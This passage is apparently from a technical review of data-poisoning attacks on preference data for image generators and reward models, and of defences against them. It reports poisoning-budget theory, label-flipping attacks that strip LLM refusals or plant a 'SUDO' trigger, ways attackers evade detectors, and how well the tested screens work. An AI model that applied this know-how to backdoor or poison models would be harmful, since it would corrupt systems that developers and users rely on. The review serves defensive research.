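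Theory helps explain when a small number is enough. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, analyse an attacker who adds whole preference pairs, and who can find a pair with any desired difference in features. For images, feature collision is a way of approximating this. Their reward model is linear in the features, with weights $\omega$, and the attacker wants training to end at particular weights $\omega^\dagger$. The clean data usually pull the weights away from that point, and the poisoned pairs have to cancel the pull. If a poisoned pair has feature difference $z$, its own pull along the target weights is

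$$\frac{\omega^\dagger \cdot z}{1+e^{\,\omega^\dagger \cdot z}} \;\le\; 0.278.$$

The limit holds for any $z$ the attacker chooses, because a pair the model already ranks confidently has little influence on training. Dividing the clean data's pull by 0.278 therefore gives a minimum number of poisoned pairs.

Nika and colleagues then derive a number of poisoned pairs that is always sufficient, by assuming that the clean data counteract the poisoned pairs as strongly as possible. This number grows in proportion to the clean dataset. For single images and negligible regularization (a penalty on large weights), their bound for reward-model RLHF is roughly $2\bar{n}\lVert\omega^\dagger\rVert / 0.278$, where $\bar{n}$ is the number of clean pairs. With 44,900 clean pairs and weights of length 1, this comes to about 322,000 poisoned pairs, seven times the size of the clean dataset. The 900 pairs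 in BadReward are consistent with this bound, which describes the worst case for the attacker. Most clean pairs have nothing to do with strawberries in fruit bowls, so they hardly counteract the poisoned ones.

A defender would prefer a guaranteed minimum. Nika and colleagues give one for DPO, but their formula subtracts the number of clean pairs, so for a large dataset the result is negative and provides no guarantee. They conclude that DPO resists poisoning better than reward-model RLHF when the attacker's goal is far from the original model's behaviour. The BadReward results do not fit that pattern well, since DPO was more often the easier of the two to poison. The theory assumes much simpler models, and Nika and colleagues did not test it on images.

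In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2026) worked out how an attacker who can only flip labels can achieve the same effect with fewer flips. If the columns of a matrix $\Phi$ are the feature differences of all pairs, two sets of label changes, $\zeta$ and $\zeta'$, lead to the same linear reward model whenever $\Phi\zeta = \Phi\zeta'$. When there are many more pairs than features, many sets of changes satisfy this, and the attacker can pick the one with the fewest flips.

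Kusaka and colleagues started from an existing attack that flips 5% of labels to make language models write longer answers. Their method needed 8% to 13% fewer flips on a dataset of 73,907 pairs and 20% to 30% fewer on one of 160,800 pairs. It gave no reduction on a dataset of 3,820 pairs, where features outnumbered pairs. Even the largest reduction left about 5,600 flips, and the attack also became weaker, lengthening answers by 27% instead of 55%. In tests on artificial data, the method began to reduce flips at about five pairs per feature. A reward model trained on 768 CLIP features and 44,900 pairs has 58 pairs per feature, so vote riggers might need fewer flips there too, though Kusaka and colleagues tested only text. The method doesn't help an attacker who submits collided images, because that attacker has no labels to flip.

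How many preference pairs an attacker must poison also depends on what other training data they have poisoned. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined poisoned supervised fine-tuning data with flipped preference labels in text models. With Qwen3-1.7B, poisoning up to 4% of the refusal examples in the fine-tuning data had no effect after DPO on clean preference data. Flipping 1.5% of the preference pairs alone made the model comply with 92.8% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Dividing the poison between the two stages, with 0.5% of the refusal examples and 1% of the preference pairs, raised this to 100%.

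Something similar could happen in image generators. Duan and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 to draw Donald Trump for "joker" prompts, and clean GRPO gradually removed this behavior. But a poisoned reward model might preserve such behavior. A few openly anime-style cats in the fine-tuning data might also have given GRPO something to reinforce in the one case where BadReward failed. This is speculation, but it is a reason to apply the same collection rules to the fine-tuning data and the preference data.

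### Rules about where images come from

Duan et al. and Jian and Yang tested filters, detectors and image processing, but no collection rules. The arguments for and against the rules below are therefore based on how the attack works.

Generating every image in-house is the strongest rule. If the developer runs the generators, stores the files and lets outsiders only vote, a collided image can get in only if someone alters the files afterwards. The rule excludes most public preference datasets. A developer could still use their prompts, but would have to generate new images and pay for new votes.

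As a compromise, the developer can regenerate contributors' images from stored seeds. A seed is the number that fixes a generator's starting noise. If a contributor supplies the prompt, seed, model version and settings, the developer can make the picture again and compare the two. An altered image will not match. Checking a random sample is enough to detect poisoning in most cases. If 2% of pairs are poisoned, a sample of 200 has a 98% chance of containing at least one of them. Different hardware can produce slightly different pictures from the same seed, so the developer must first measure how much unaltered copies vary. BadReward typically changed each colour value by about four steps out of 255, so the comparison should be feasible if unaltered copies vary by less than that.

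This only works for generators that the developer can run. Some of Rapidata's images come from models offered only as online services, where a developer usually can't repeat an old request exactly. An attacker could also submit genuine generated pictures of strawberries with the random seeds that produced them. Those would pass, but without the disguise they would win fewer votes.

File hashes solve the narrower problem of detecting images swapped between generation and training. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one pixel of the file changes. Developers can record it when the generator produces the image and check it just before training. This matters most for datasets that consist of web links, because whoever later controls the address can replace the picture. The hashes must be stored out of the intruder's reach. They cannot show that the first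 version was free of poisoned pairs, so a dataset published by the attacker will pass every check. Resizing or compression also changes the hash, so developers need to keep the original files.

### Rules about contributors and votes

A cap on contributions makes the attack more laborious. If each account may submit at most 50 pairs, placing 900 poisoned pairs takes 18 accounts. Whether that deters anyone depends on how hard it is to open an account, so a cap does little without some check on identity. The cap should also be a fixed number rather than a percentage, because a 1% cap on a dataset of 5 million pairs would let one person add 50,000.

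Caps work better if the developer also counts contributions by topic. In the earlier example, with about 450 clean fruit pairs and 900 poisoned ones, the attacker supplied two-thirds of all the fruit pairs but only 2% of the dataset. A developer who checks which accounts supplied the pairs for each common phrase would notice this, unless the attacker had used many accounts. The training methods that guarantee a limit on the damage by splitting data by contributor also require contributor records.

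Known-answer checks are the standard quality control on annotation platforms. The platform mixes in some pairs whose right answer it already knows, and lowers the trust score of anyone who gets too many wrong. This catches bots, careless workers and people who always vote dishonestly. But the checks test annotators, and in a clean-label attack the annotators are honest. They answer the test pairs correctly, keep their high trust scores, and then choose the collided image because it looks better. Asking more people to judge the same pair only makes the label more certain. Duan and colleagues write that their images pass such checks "by construction". They did not test this on a platform, but their argument is convincing.

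The checks can also miss a careful vote rigger who answers honestly except on fruit prompts. To catch this person, the platform would have to guess the subject in advance and include test pairs about fruit in which the worse picture contains strawberries.

Some quality filters may help the attacker. Developers often keep pairs in which one image is clearly better, and BadReward's pairs are designed to have a wide gap in quality. If a filter discarded the half of the clean pairs that were closest in quality and kept all the poisoned ones, the poison ratio would rise from 2% to nearly 4%.

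An easy change would be to accept single images instead of ready-made pairs. If the developer then paired each submission with an image of similar quality, a collided image would lose about half the time, and each loss would push the reward away from the target concept. But pairing high-scoring images with low-scoring ones, as Meituan does for LongCat-Image, would give a good-looking collided image the weak opponent that the attacker wants.

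### AI judges in place of people

Developers can also have a vision-language model compare the images. Duan and colleagues mention this possibility but say they did not test whether such a judge would prefer the collided image. They cite Xu and colleagues' Qwen-Image-2.0-RL report as an example, but it fits poorly because that team trained its reward models on scores from human annotators.

The outcome may depend on the judge's encoder. If it is very different from the encoder under attack, the judge might detect an ordinary bowl of fruit and score that picture higher, as people do. If the encoder is the same, the judge might detect strawberries that nobody asked for and score the picture lower, which would partly defeat the attack. However, an attacker who knew the judge could also alter the picture to raise its score.

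Adding a second AI judge may not help much. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) studied ordinary generated images, without an attacker. One vision-language model picked the best of 16 images for each prompt, and some of its picks were wrong. A larger judge from the same family was lenient towards the same wrong picks, and so was a judge from another developer, built on a different language model. Models trained by different groups can evidently miss the same errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent people would be.

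### Rewards that use no outside preferences

A developer can avoid poisoned preference data by training without it. Sanderson and colleagues leave GRPO out of their attacks on text models for this reason. The form of GRPO they consider uses a fixed rule to check each answer, for example whether a mathematics solution is correct, so there are no outside preference labels to poison. Their argument does not cover GRPO for image generators when the scores come from a reward model trained on human choices, which is the setting BadReward attacks.

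Some properties of images do allow such rules. Software can count objects, check their colours or read the text on a sign, and the Flow-GRPO experiments used rewards of this kind. No comparable rule exists for whether a picture is beautiful, and judgements of beauty are a large part of what developers want from human feedback. A learned reward remains open to attack even if developers add a rule-based one. The rule may not catch the attack either, since a bowl of fruit with added strawberries would still pass a check for a bowl of fruit.

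Written criteria are a middle course. In *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026), a vision-language model scores images against a list of plain-language rules, and the researchers used these scores to tune Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO. The rules may still carry outside preferences, because the researchers treat test data from two human-preference datasets as in-distribution, which suggests that the rules come from similar data. But people can read the rules before training starts. A reviewer would probably question a rule that favored strawberries, but could not see the same preference in a reward model's weights. Reading the rules would not reveal errors in how the vision-language model perceives images, so its encoder would still need protection.

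## Can statistical screening find the poisoned pairs?

A developer who downloads a finished preference dataset can't control who supplied the images, but can still look for statistically unusual pairs and delete them before training. Duan and colleagues tried six detectors on the image-generator preference data from their own attack. The best one caught 23.8% of the poisoned pairs at a false-positive rate of 5%, and some of those detections may be due to a quirk of the experiment.

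### Six detectors on BadReward's data

Four of the detectors use only the frozen encoder's features, either those of the chosen image or the difference between the features of the two images in a pair. Two of these four use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a list of features $f$ lies from the average $\mu$, relative to how much the data normally vary in that direction:

$$d(f)=\sqrt{(f-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}(f-\mu)}.$$

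The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Suppose one feature typically varies by 3 units and another by 0.5. An image 3 units from the average in the first feature has a distance of 1, but the same difference in the second feature gives a distance of 6. The measure works best when clean data form a single, roughly oval cloud.

Isolation Forest, which the other two use, does not assume the data has a particular shape. It picks a feature at random, splits the data at a random value, and keeps splitting each part in the same way until every example is alone. Unusual examples are usually alone after a few splits. The method repeats this process many times and flags the examples that took the fewest splits on average to isolate.

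The remaining two detectors need a reward model trained on clean pairs. A collided image has the features of something the prompt never mentioned, so a clean reward model should give it a low score. One detector uses the chosen image's score, and the other uses the gap between the chosen and rejected images' scores. Both express the result as a z-score, the number of standard deviations from the average. However, a developer with a doubtful dataset may have no pairs known to be clean.

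None of the six detectors assumes that poisoned pairs are mislabelled. Duan and colleagues chose them for this reason and left out spectral signatures, a well-known method that does make this assumption. The table shows the results as AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random poisoned pair as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Detector | Applied to | AUROC | Poison caught at 1% false positives | Poison caught at 5% false positives |
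|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | chosen image | 0.808 | 6.4% | 23.8% |
| Isolation Forest | chosen image | 0.417 | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Mahalanobis distance | difference | 0.529 | 1.1% | 5.3% |
| Isolation Forest | difference | 0.389 | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| Reward z-score | chosen image's score | 0.657 | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| Reward z-score | gap between scores | 0.670 | 1.1% | 4.5% |

An AUROC of 0.808 overstates how useful the screening is, because it measures the ranking of all the pairs. A developer deletes only the most suspicious few percent, and many of those pairs are unusual but clean.

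Even the 0.808 may overstate how well the detector works. As Duan and colleagues point out, the poisoned images came from Flux.1 and the clean ones from 18 generators, so the detector may partly be recognizing the style of Flux.1. The third row of the table supports this. Subtracting one image's features from the other's removes much of what they share, such as the generator's style and the subject. The effect of the collision should remain, because the attacker alters only the chosen image, yet the AUROC drops to 0.529. This is not conclusive, because subtraction also adds noise from the rejected image. In any case, an attacker could avoid the mismatch by making the base images with the same generators as the clean data.

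The poor results make sense because these detectors use the features of the encoder under attack. In those features, a collided image of a fruit bowl resembles a real picture of strawberries, which is ordinary in such a dataset. This could also be why Isolation Forest did worse than chance, rating the poisoned images as more typical than the clean ones.

The reward detectors have a similar problem. Clean reward models preferred the image with strawberries in 52% to 56% of comparisons, so they would not be expected to give a collided fruit bowl a low score. Blood should be easier to detect, because the clean models preferred the bloody image in only 8% to 26% of comparisons. The published table doesn't show whether it was, because it gives a single figure per detector for all concepts. Looking for unusually high scores as well did not help.

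The attacker in this test did not try to evade the detectors. An adaptive attacker could limit the Mahalanobis distance of each collided image while matching its features, and the detectors would probably score even lower.

### What filtering leaves behind

Suppose a dataset has 44,000 clean pairs and 900 poisoned ones, a poison ratio of 2%. The developer runs the best detector at a false-positive rate of 5% and deletes everything it flags. That removes about 214 poisoned pairs and 2,200 clean ones, so only 9% of the deleted pairs were poisoned. The remaining dataset has 686 poisoned pairs and 41,800 clean ones, so the poison ratio is still about 1.6%. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the developer would delete 58 poisoned pairs and 440 clean ones, leaving a ratio of 1.9%.

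Most flagged pairs are clean because clean pairs outnumber poisoned ones 49 to 1 before screening. Having people inspect the 2,414 flagged pairs would not help much, since annotators in the BadReward study who were looking for anomalies flagged only one of 120 collided images.

The drop from 2% to 1.6% probably makes little difference. Duan and colleagues measured the average gap in reward between images with and without strawberries at different poison ratios, on a scale from −1 to 1. The gap peaked at about 0.6 at a ratio of 1.5% and then shrank slightly. By this measure, a dataset with 1.6% poison is about as harmful as one with 2%, although the reward control rate was still rising.

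However, this experiment covered only strawberries and one reward model. The attacker also set the labels and did not disguise the images. Collided images with honest labels might lose their effect sooner as the ratio falls, though at 2% they produced a larger reward gap than the undisguised images.

A detector with a 5% false-positive rate would have to catch about 77% of the poisoned pairs to bring the poisoning ratio down to 0.5%, the lowest that Duan and colleagues tested. About 210 poisoned pairs would still remain.

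The same weak detector could be more useful if the developer counted its flags by subject instead of deleting individual pairs. Suppose again that 1% of clean prompts mention fruit, which gives about 450 clean fruit pairs. The detector would flag about 22 of these and 214 of the 900 poisoned pairs. It would therefore flag 17.5% of all fruit pairs, compared with 5% of other pairs, a difference far too large to be chance.

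Some unpoisoned subjects would also have high rates because their features are unusual. The developer would have to examine the most-flagged phrases one by one, and an attacker could spread the poison over several phrases. Duan and colleagues did not test this kind of count, but it needs only the scores they already computed.

### Density filters on vision-language data

Another family of detectors measures how crowded the space around an image is, without using labels. The simplest, k-distance, flags images whose features are far from their $k$-th nearest neighbour. SLOF compares this distance with the same distance for the neighbours, so an image counts as unusual only if it is more isolated than they are. DAO also adjusts for the number of directions in which the data vary locally.

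Jian and Yang tested all three on preference data for vision-language models, in the car and traffic-light tasks. They mixed clean and poisoned images and computed features with two versions of CLIP. The table gives the percentage of all poisoned images that were removed.

| Filter | Small CLIP, 5% removed | Small CLIP, 10% removed | Large CLIP, 5% removed | Large CLIP, 10% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
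| Random removal | 5.00 | 10.00 | 5.00 | 10.00 |
| k-distance | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| DAO | 0.16 | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.98 |
| SLOF | 3.50 | 8.46 | 4.88 | 12.93 |

SLOF beat random removal in only one of four cases, by less than 3 percentage points. The other two filters removed almost no poison, so they would have raised the poison ratio.

Results this far below random suggest that the poisoned images were unusually close to their neighbours. A likely reason, which Jian and Yang don't discuss, is that they allowed several poisoned pairs to use the same photograph, each with its own small alteration. In the car task, a poison ratio of 5% means about 614 pairs built from 232 base photographs. The training data must therefore have contained many near-copies, and near-copies are each other's nearest neighbours.

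If so, a search for near-duplicates would have found much of this poison. The same search would be less effective against image-generator poisoning, because an attacker can easily generate a new base image for every pair.

The filters also differed from the detectors in the BadReward study because they used CLIP, which was not the encoder that Jian and Yang attacked. An altered photograph of a blue car therefore probably still resembled a blue car in CLIP's embeddings. The BadReward detectors used the attacked encoder, in which the collided image resembled the target concept. In both cases the image looks ordinary, so a detector that searches for unusual images has little evidence to use.

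### Deep k-NN and the missing class labels

One detector found nearly all feature collisions, but it was tested on image classifiers. In *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019) looked for images whose features conflict with their labels. A frog image altered to have features like an airplane's is still labelled "frog", but most images with similar features are labelled "airplane". Deep k-NN finds the $k$ nearest neighbours of each training image in feature space and removes the image if its label is not the most common one among them.

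The other poisoned frogs are also neighbours, and their labels count as votes for "frog". The developer needs $k$ to be more than twice the number of poisoned images so that the real airplanes outnumber them. Peri and colleagues recommend setting $k$ to between one and two times the number of images in a class, which is usually large enough even if the developer doesn't know how many images are poisoned.

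In a test on 16 sets of 50 feature-collision images, with $k$ = 5,000, the method removed 799 of the 800 poisoned images and only 0.6% of the clean ones, and every attack failed. A method that removes the images furthest from the centre of their class caught only 395 of the poisoned images and removed 1% of the clean ones.

Deep k-NN did much less well against other attacks on classifiers. The Bullseye Polytope attack surrounds the target with poisoned images instead of placing each one on top of it. *Bullseye Polytope* (2020) reports that, for small values of $k$, Deep k-NN discarded fewer of these images than of images from an earlier attack of the same kind. Another attack, Witches' Brew, matches the effect on training instead of the features. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) reports that Deep k-NN reduced its success rate only from 25% to 21%.

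BadReward uses feature collision, but preference data have no class labels. "Chosen" and "rejected" can't replace them, because the same picture can win one comparison and lose another. The neighbours of a collided fruit bowl are pictures of strawberries, some of which won and some of which lost, so there is no label conflict to detect.

The prompts might serve as labels instead. If a picture's prompt says only "fruit" but its neighbours' prompts mention strawberries, the pair may be poisoned. But with 900 poisoned pairs about the same concept, $k$ would have to exceed 1,800, and the dataset would need enough clean strawberry pictures to outnumber the poisoned ones among the neighbours. If 1% of the 88,000 clean images show strawberries, there are only 880, which is too few.

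Peri and colleagues had a similar problem when the target class was small. Deep k-NN became less reliable once that class had fewer than 70% as many images as the others. They solved this by copying images from small classes until all classes were the same size, but free-form prompts have no fixed list of classes to balance. A developer might make a prompt-based version workable by adding captioned pictures of many common objects from a trusted source. But clean generators often add strawberries to fruit bowls when the prompt doesn't mention them, and this version would flag those pictures too.

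The spectral signatures method also depends on classes. For each class, it subtracts the average features, finds the direction in which the images vary most, and removes the images that lie furthest out along it. Mislabelled poisoned images form a small group with features from another class, so they tend to lie far from the average.

A developer could treat all chosen images for fruit prompts as one class, but the method might then remove the wrong images. In the running example, two-thirds of those images are poisoned, so the clean images are twice as far from the average as the poisoned ones. The method scores each image by its squared distance from the average, so the clean images would score about four times as high and the developer would delete them first. If fruit appeared in 5% of prompts instead of 1%, the poisoned images would be a minority and the method could work, provided that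 fruit pictures vary more in strawberries than in anything else.

### Why relabelling keeps the poison

A sensible check against dishonest votes is to ask new people to judge each pair and delete the pairs where they disagree with the original label, since a voter who marks the worse image as chosen will often be overruled. The check is much less useful against collided images, because honest annotators keep choosing them. As Duan and colleagues note, their blind study amounts to such a check, and 91.67% of the poisoned pairs passed.

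Relabelling can even raise the poison ratio, because people disagree more about clean pairs than about poisoned ones. ImageReward annotators agreed with each other on about 65% of pairs. If the same holds here, collecting one new vote per pair and dropping every pair where it contradicts the original label would keep 28,600 of 44,000 clean pairs. Individual annotators in the BadReward study chose the collided image in 78% to 89% of cases, so between 705 and 803 of the 900 poisoned pairs would remain. The ratio would rise from 2% to between 2.4% and 2.7%.

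More votes per pair would keep more of the clean data. But even if the new annotators agreed with every clean label, deleting the 8% of poisoned pairs that fail the screening would only lower the poisoning ratio to 1.8%.

### Watching how pairs behave during training

The detectors so far examine the data before training, but a developer can also observe the effect of each example while the model learns. The simplest way is to look for examples with a high loss, which the model fits poorly. Yang and colleagues found that, on image classifiers, deleting the examples with the highest loss or lowest confidence removed more clean images than effective poison. This method would probably do no better on BadReward's pairs, where the chosen image is clearly superior and the label is easy to fit.

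EPIC, a method from Yang and colleagues, screens training images by their gradients, which describe how each image would change the model's weights. It picks 10% to 30% of the images in each class as representatives and assigns every other image to the representative with the most similar gradient. It then deletes any representative that has no other images assigned to it, and repeats the process throughout training. According to Yang and colleagues, effective poisoned images become isolated because their gradients move away from those of their own class, each along a different path.

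EPIC reduced the success rate of feature collision from 40% to 0% in 20 trials with a frozen encoder, with no loss of accuracy. It also reduced the success rate of Bullseye Polytope from 86% to 1% under the same conditions. On networks trained from scratch, it reduced the success rate of Witches' Brew from 45% to 1%, but accuracy on clean images also fell from 95% to 90%.

The frozen-encoder results are the most relevant to reward models, but three differences could stop EPIC from working on preference pairs. EPIC needs class labels, because it compares each image only with others in its class. The attacks it stopped aimed to change the label of one particular picture, whereas BadReward teaches a general preference. BadReward's poisoned pairs also may not be isolated. In the earlier two-feature example, every poisoned pair pushes the weights in the same direction, so they form a cluster,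 which EPIC would keep.

Real collided images match different pictures of strawberries, so their gradients would vary more than in this example, though only an experiment could show how much more. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could defeat EPIC by creating clusters of effective poison. They expected this to take considerable resources in attacks on classifiers, but BadReward may create such clusters without being designed to.

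### Influence scores

An influence score estimates how much one training example pushes the model towards a particular behaviour. It multiplies the example's gradient by the gradient of that behaviour, so the score is high when both point the same way. For a linear reward model, the influence of a preference pair on the preference for strawberries is proportional to

$$(1-P)\,\big(\phi(x_w)-\phi(x_l)\big)\cdot\big(\phi_{\text{with}}-\phi_{\text{without}}\big),$$

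where $\phi_{\text{with}}$ and $\phi_{\text{without}}$ are the features of a fruit bowl with and without strawberries. If those two pictures differ by 1 in the concept feature and in nothing else, a clean pair from the two-feature example scores 0. A poisoned pair scores 0.8, multiplied by $1-P$. Sorting by this score would separate the two groups perfectly. A real encoder would give a less clean result.

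Jian and Yang used a score of this kind for the opposite purpose, to pick the most effective poison for vision-language models. In a test on the car task, the score's predictions closely matched the actual effect of one training step. The highest-scoring pairs weakened the model's preference for the correct answer the most, and the lowest-scoring ones strengthened it. All the candidates were poisoned, so the test does not show how well the score separates poisoned pairs from clean ones.

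Developers would also do well to compute influence early in training, not only on the finished model. After training, the scores of the same poisoned pairs had fallen in all three tasks, because the model had already learned from them. The formula above would show a similar drop, since $1-P$ shrinks as the model fits a pair.

The main difficulty is that the defender, unlike the attacker, doesn't know the target behaviour. A developer could test each of 1,000 common phrases with each of 1,000 possible concepts. For a small network on 768 CLIP features, a single graphics card could handle these million combinations. A search this broad would be impractical with a vision-language model, because each gradient can have billions of entries.

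A long list of pairs with strong influence would also include many based on real preferences. Annotators may well like bright skies or smiling faces, and a pair that reflects such a preference is not poisoned. Influence scores are probably most useful for helping to find the pairs responsible once another check has raised a specific suspicion.

### Sparse-autoencoder audits

Sparse autoencoders could help a developer who doesn't know which concept to look for. These networks express a model's internal activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Many entries correspond to an idea people can name, such as refusing to help with a crime. The evidence so far comes only from text reward models.

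Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 entries on the activations of a text reward model. For each entry $i$, they added up its activity over all chosen answers ($h_i^+$) and all rejected answers ($h_i^-$) and computed a contrast:

$$s_i=\frac{h_i^+-h_i^-}{h_i^++h_i^-+C}.$$

The constant $C$ keeps rarely active entries from getting extreme values. GPT-4o then rated the entries with the strongest contrast for relevance to safety, and the team kept 32. They used these to score every preference pair and deleted the lowest-scoring pairs.

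Deleting 4% of the pairs raised a 1-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy on a safety test from 92.3% to 94.2%, compared with 93.0% after deleting the same number at random. For a 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 94.9% to 96.5%, compared with 94.3% after random deletion. Deleting more than 4% brought no further gain.

These improvements are modest, and they came from removing ordinary noise from a dataset without planted poison. Shi and colleagues also used their scores for an attack, flipping the labels of the 0.5% of pairs that contributed most to safety. The smaller model's safety accuracy fell to 83.1%, while its general chat score barely changed. They did not test whether an audit could find the flipped pairs. They also decided in advance to look for safety, whereas an attacker might target something else, such as strawberries or eyeglasses.

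*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) comes closer to detecting an attack. It compares how well sparse-autoencoder features and a reward model's raw activations can be used to recognise altered text inputs that reverse the model's preference. Poisoned training data had given one of the models a backdoor triggered by the word "SUDO". On a dataset about harmlessness, a small classifier recognised inputs with the trigger 54.3% of the time from raw activations, close to guessing, and 92.7% of the time from sparse features. For paraphrased answers that reversed another model's preference, accuracy rose from 50.9% to 94.6%.

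But the classifier had learned from labelled examples of each kind of alteration, so the result does not show that sparse features can reveal an unknown attack in a training set. A developer of image generators could produce such examples by making their own collided images, but it is unclear whether a classifier trained on collisions with dogs and bicycles would recognise one with strawberries. Detection would be hardest when the collision is nearly perfect, because the encoder's output for an altered fruit bowl would then be almost the same as for real strawberries.

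However, a near-perfect collision also makes the target concept easier to find in an audit like the one in *SAFER*. Suppose a sparse autoencoder applied to the chosen and rejected images for fruit prompts has an entry for strawberries. In 900 poisoned pairs, this entry has an activity of 0.8 in the chosen image and 0 in the rejected one. In the 450 clean pairs, about 6% of the images on each side contain strawberries, with an activity of 1. The total activity is 747 for chosen images and 27 for rejected ones. Leaving out $C$, the contrast is 0.93, close to the maximum of 1. The strongest safety entry in *SAFER* had a contrast of 0.59.

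The developer could do this without suspecting strawberries beforehand, by computing the contrasts for every common phrase and checking the highest ones for features that the prompts didn't specify. If "strawberries" appeared under "fruit", they could inspect or delete the pairs that contributed most. As with influence scores, the list would include honest preferences, and someone would have to judge which entries look planted. A planted preference for eyeglasses on old people, for example, might pass as a harmless stereotype that annotators share.

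## Can a second look at the image expose or erase the alteration?

A collided image fools one particular encoder but not people, and outlier detectors that use a single set of features mostly miss it. A developer could compare two independent readings of each image and flag the images where they differ. The developer could also process every image before training to try to destroy the alteration.

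In the June 2025 version of their study, Duan and colleagues proposed cross-checks with other models but did not test them. None of the six detectors in the current version compares two encoders. Jian and Yang could have run a cross-check, since they attacked Qwen3-VL-2B and ran their density filters on CLIP features, but they did not compare the two models' readings of an image. Nobody seems to have tested a cross-check on preference data yet. The nearest evidence comes from attacks on finished vision-language models and from tools artists use to protect their pictures.

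### Comparing two encoders

Suppose two encoders, A and B, can each rate how strongly an image $x$ shows a concept $c$, on a scale where 0 is the average for the dataset and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The check is the difference between the two ratings:

$$d_c(x) = s_c^{A}(x) - s_c^{B}(x).$$

A picture of real strawberries might get a rating of 3 from both encoders, so the difference is 0. A collided fruit bowl might get 3 from A, the encoder under attack, and 0 from B. If the two encoders' ratings of clean images typically differ by 0.5, a difference of 3 is six times the usual one.

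The developer doesn't know which concept to look for and might have to test 1,000. With that many comparisons, chance alone would typically give a clean image one difference of about 1.6. A difference of 3 would still stand out, but if the alteration also raised B's rating to 1.5, the remaining difference would be too small to distinguish from chance.

A similar check works for encoders that can't rate words. The nearest neighbours of a collided fruit bowl are pictures of strawberries in the attacked encoder's features, but fruit bowls in the other encoder's. The developer counts how many neighbours the two lists share. Unlike Deep k-NN, this check needs no class labels. The neighbours should come from a trusted collection of images. If they came from the poisoned dataset, 900 collided fruit bowls would be close to one another in both encoders, and the lists would look similar despite the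 attack.

Both checks work only if the alteration has little effect on the second encoder. In Schwarzschild and colleagues' tests on image classifiers, plain feature collision rarely succeeded when the victim used a different encoder. The DPOison-VL alterations carried over better to other models.

BadReward also reports LPIPS scores, which compare two pictures through the features of a separate image-recognition network. Identical pictures score 0. Collided images scored 0.22 to 0.23 against their base images, which Duan and colleagues consider relatively small. At least one other network therefore responds to the alteration, though the scores don't show whether the picture's features move towards strawberries in that network too.

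### Captions and regenerated pictures

*MirrorCheck* (Fares, Ziu and colleagues, 2024) presents a check for images that an attacker has altered to mislead an already trained vision-language model, not for poisoned training data. The model under attack describes the input image, a text-to-image generator draws a new picture from the description, and separate encoders measure how similar the two images are. If an altered photograph of a dog makes the model write "a red bus", the generator draws a bus, the encoders find little similarity to the dog, and the check flags the photograph.

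When BLIP wrote the descriptions and a single encoder compared the pictures, the average similarity was 0.71 for clean images and about 0.5 for altered ones. Detection accuracy ranged from 89% to 97% with BLIP, depending on the attack and the settings, and from 73% to 85% with LLaVA, another vision-language model.

The method could carry over fairly directly to a reward model with a BLIP encoder, because BLIP models can also write captions. CLIP can't, so the developer would need an independent vision-language model to describe the picture, and would then measure how well the description matches the picture's CLIP features.

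An accuracy of 92% would be a large improvement on the detectors in the BadReward study. If the error rate were the same for clean and altered images, the developer would remove 828 of 900 poisoned pairs and 3,520 of 44,000 clean ones. The poison ratio would drop from 2% to about 0.2%.

This is probably too optimistic, because the attacks on captioning models are designed to make the whole description wrong, whereas BadReward adds one detail to an otherwise similar scene. "A bowl of fruit" is an accurate description with or without strawberries. A developer would probably do better to ask the independent model about specific features, such as whether the picture contains strawberries, and compare its answers with the attacked encoder's ratings.

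### Decoding what the generator learns from

Under DPO, the attack targets the encoder that compresses the generator's training images. This encoder comes with a decoder that turns the compressed images back into pictures, so a developer can encode and decode an image to see what the generator will learn from. An ordinary image comes back almost unchanged. A perfect collision would come back as a bowl of strawberries, and a partial one should change at least somewhat in that direction.

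IMPRESS, a related method used on protected artwork, treats an image as suspect when the encoder and decoder don't reproduce it consistently, as described in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (Martin, Chan and Ma, 2025). Martin and colleagues note that other researchers dispute how well it works in realistic conditions.

For preference data, the developer could show annotators the decoded pictures instead of the submitted ones. Visible strawberries would spoil the disguise and lose the attacker votes. But a trace too faint for people to notice might still influence the generator if it occurred in 900 pairs. Neither Duan and colleagues nor Jian and Yang tried this check, which takes only one pass through a network that the developer already has.

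### Detectors trained on Glaze and Nightshade

Artists use the programs Glaze and Nightshade to alter their pictures before publishing them, so that image generators learn the wrong thing from them. Nightshade uses much the same technique as BadReward, for example moving the features of a dog picture towards those of a cat. Glaze does something similar with artistic style.

*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) trained a detector on images altered with protection tools such as Nightshade. It recognised 99.98% of Nightshade images and flagged no clean ones. At that rate it would miss, on average, less than one of BadReward's 900 poisoned images. A single detector also worked on images from several protection tools.

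In the detector that Martin and colleagues describe, a network learns to reconstruct only the pattern that the tool added to a picture. For a clean picture, the reconstruction should be nearly blank. The detector measures how much information the reconstruction contains and flags the picture if the amount is above a threshold.

Their analysis helps explain why this works where outlier detection fails. Protected images stayed grouped mainly by subject and formed subgroups within those groups. A method that searches for images far from all others would miss such a subgroup, but a network that has learned the pattern can detect it. The alterations also followed each picture's dominant lines and textures instead of resembling random noise. Applying both programs to the same picture made the alteration easier to detect.

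A developer could train a similar detector on collided images, because Duan and colleagues have published their code and anyone with the encoder can produce thousands of examples. However, Foerster and colleagues knew which programs had altered the pictures. Glaze and Nightshade had more than 8.8 million downloads between them, according to the LightShed project page, and everyone who uses such a program gets the same kind of pattern. An attacker on preference data can instead write a private variant.

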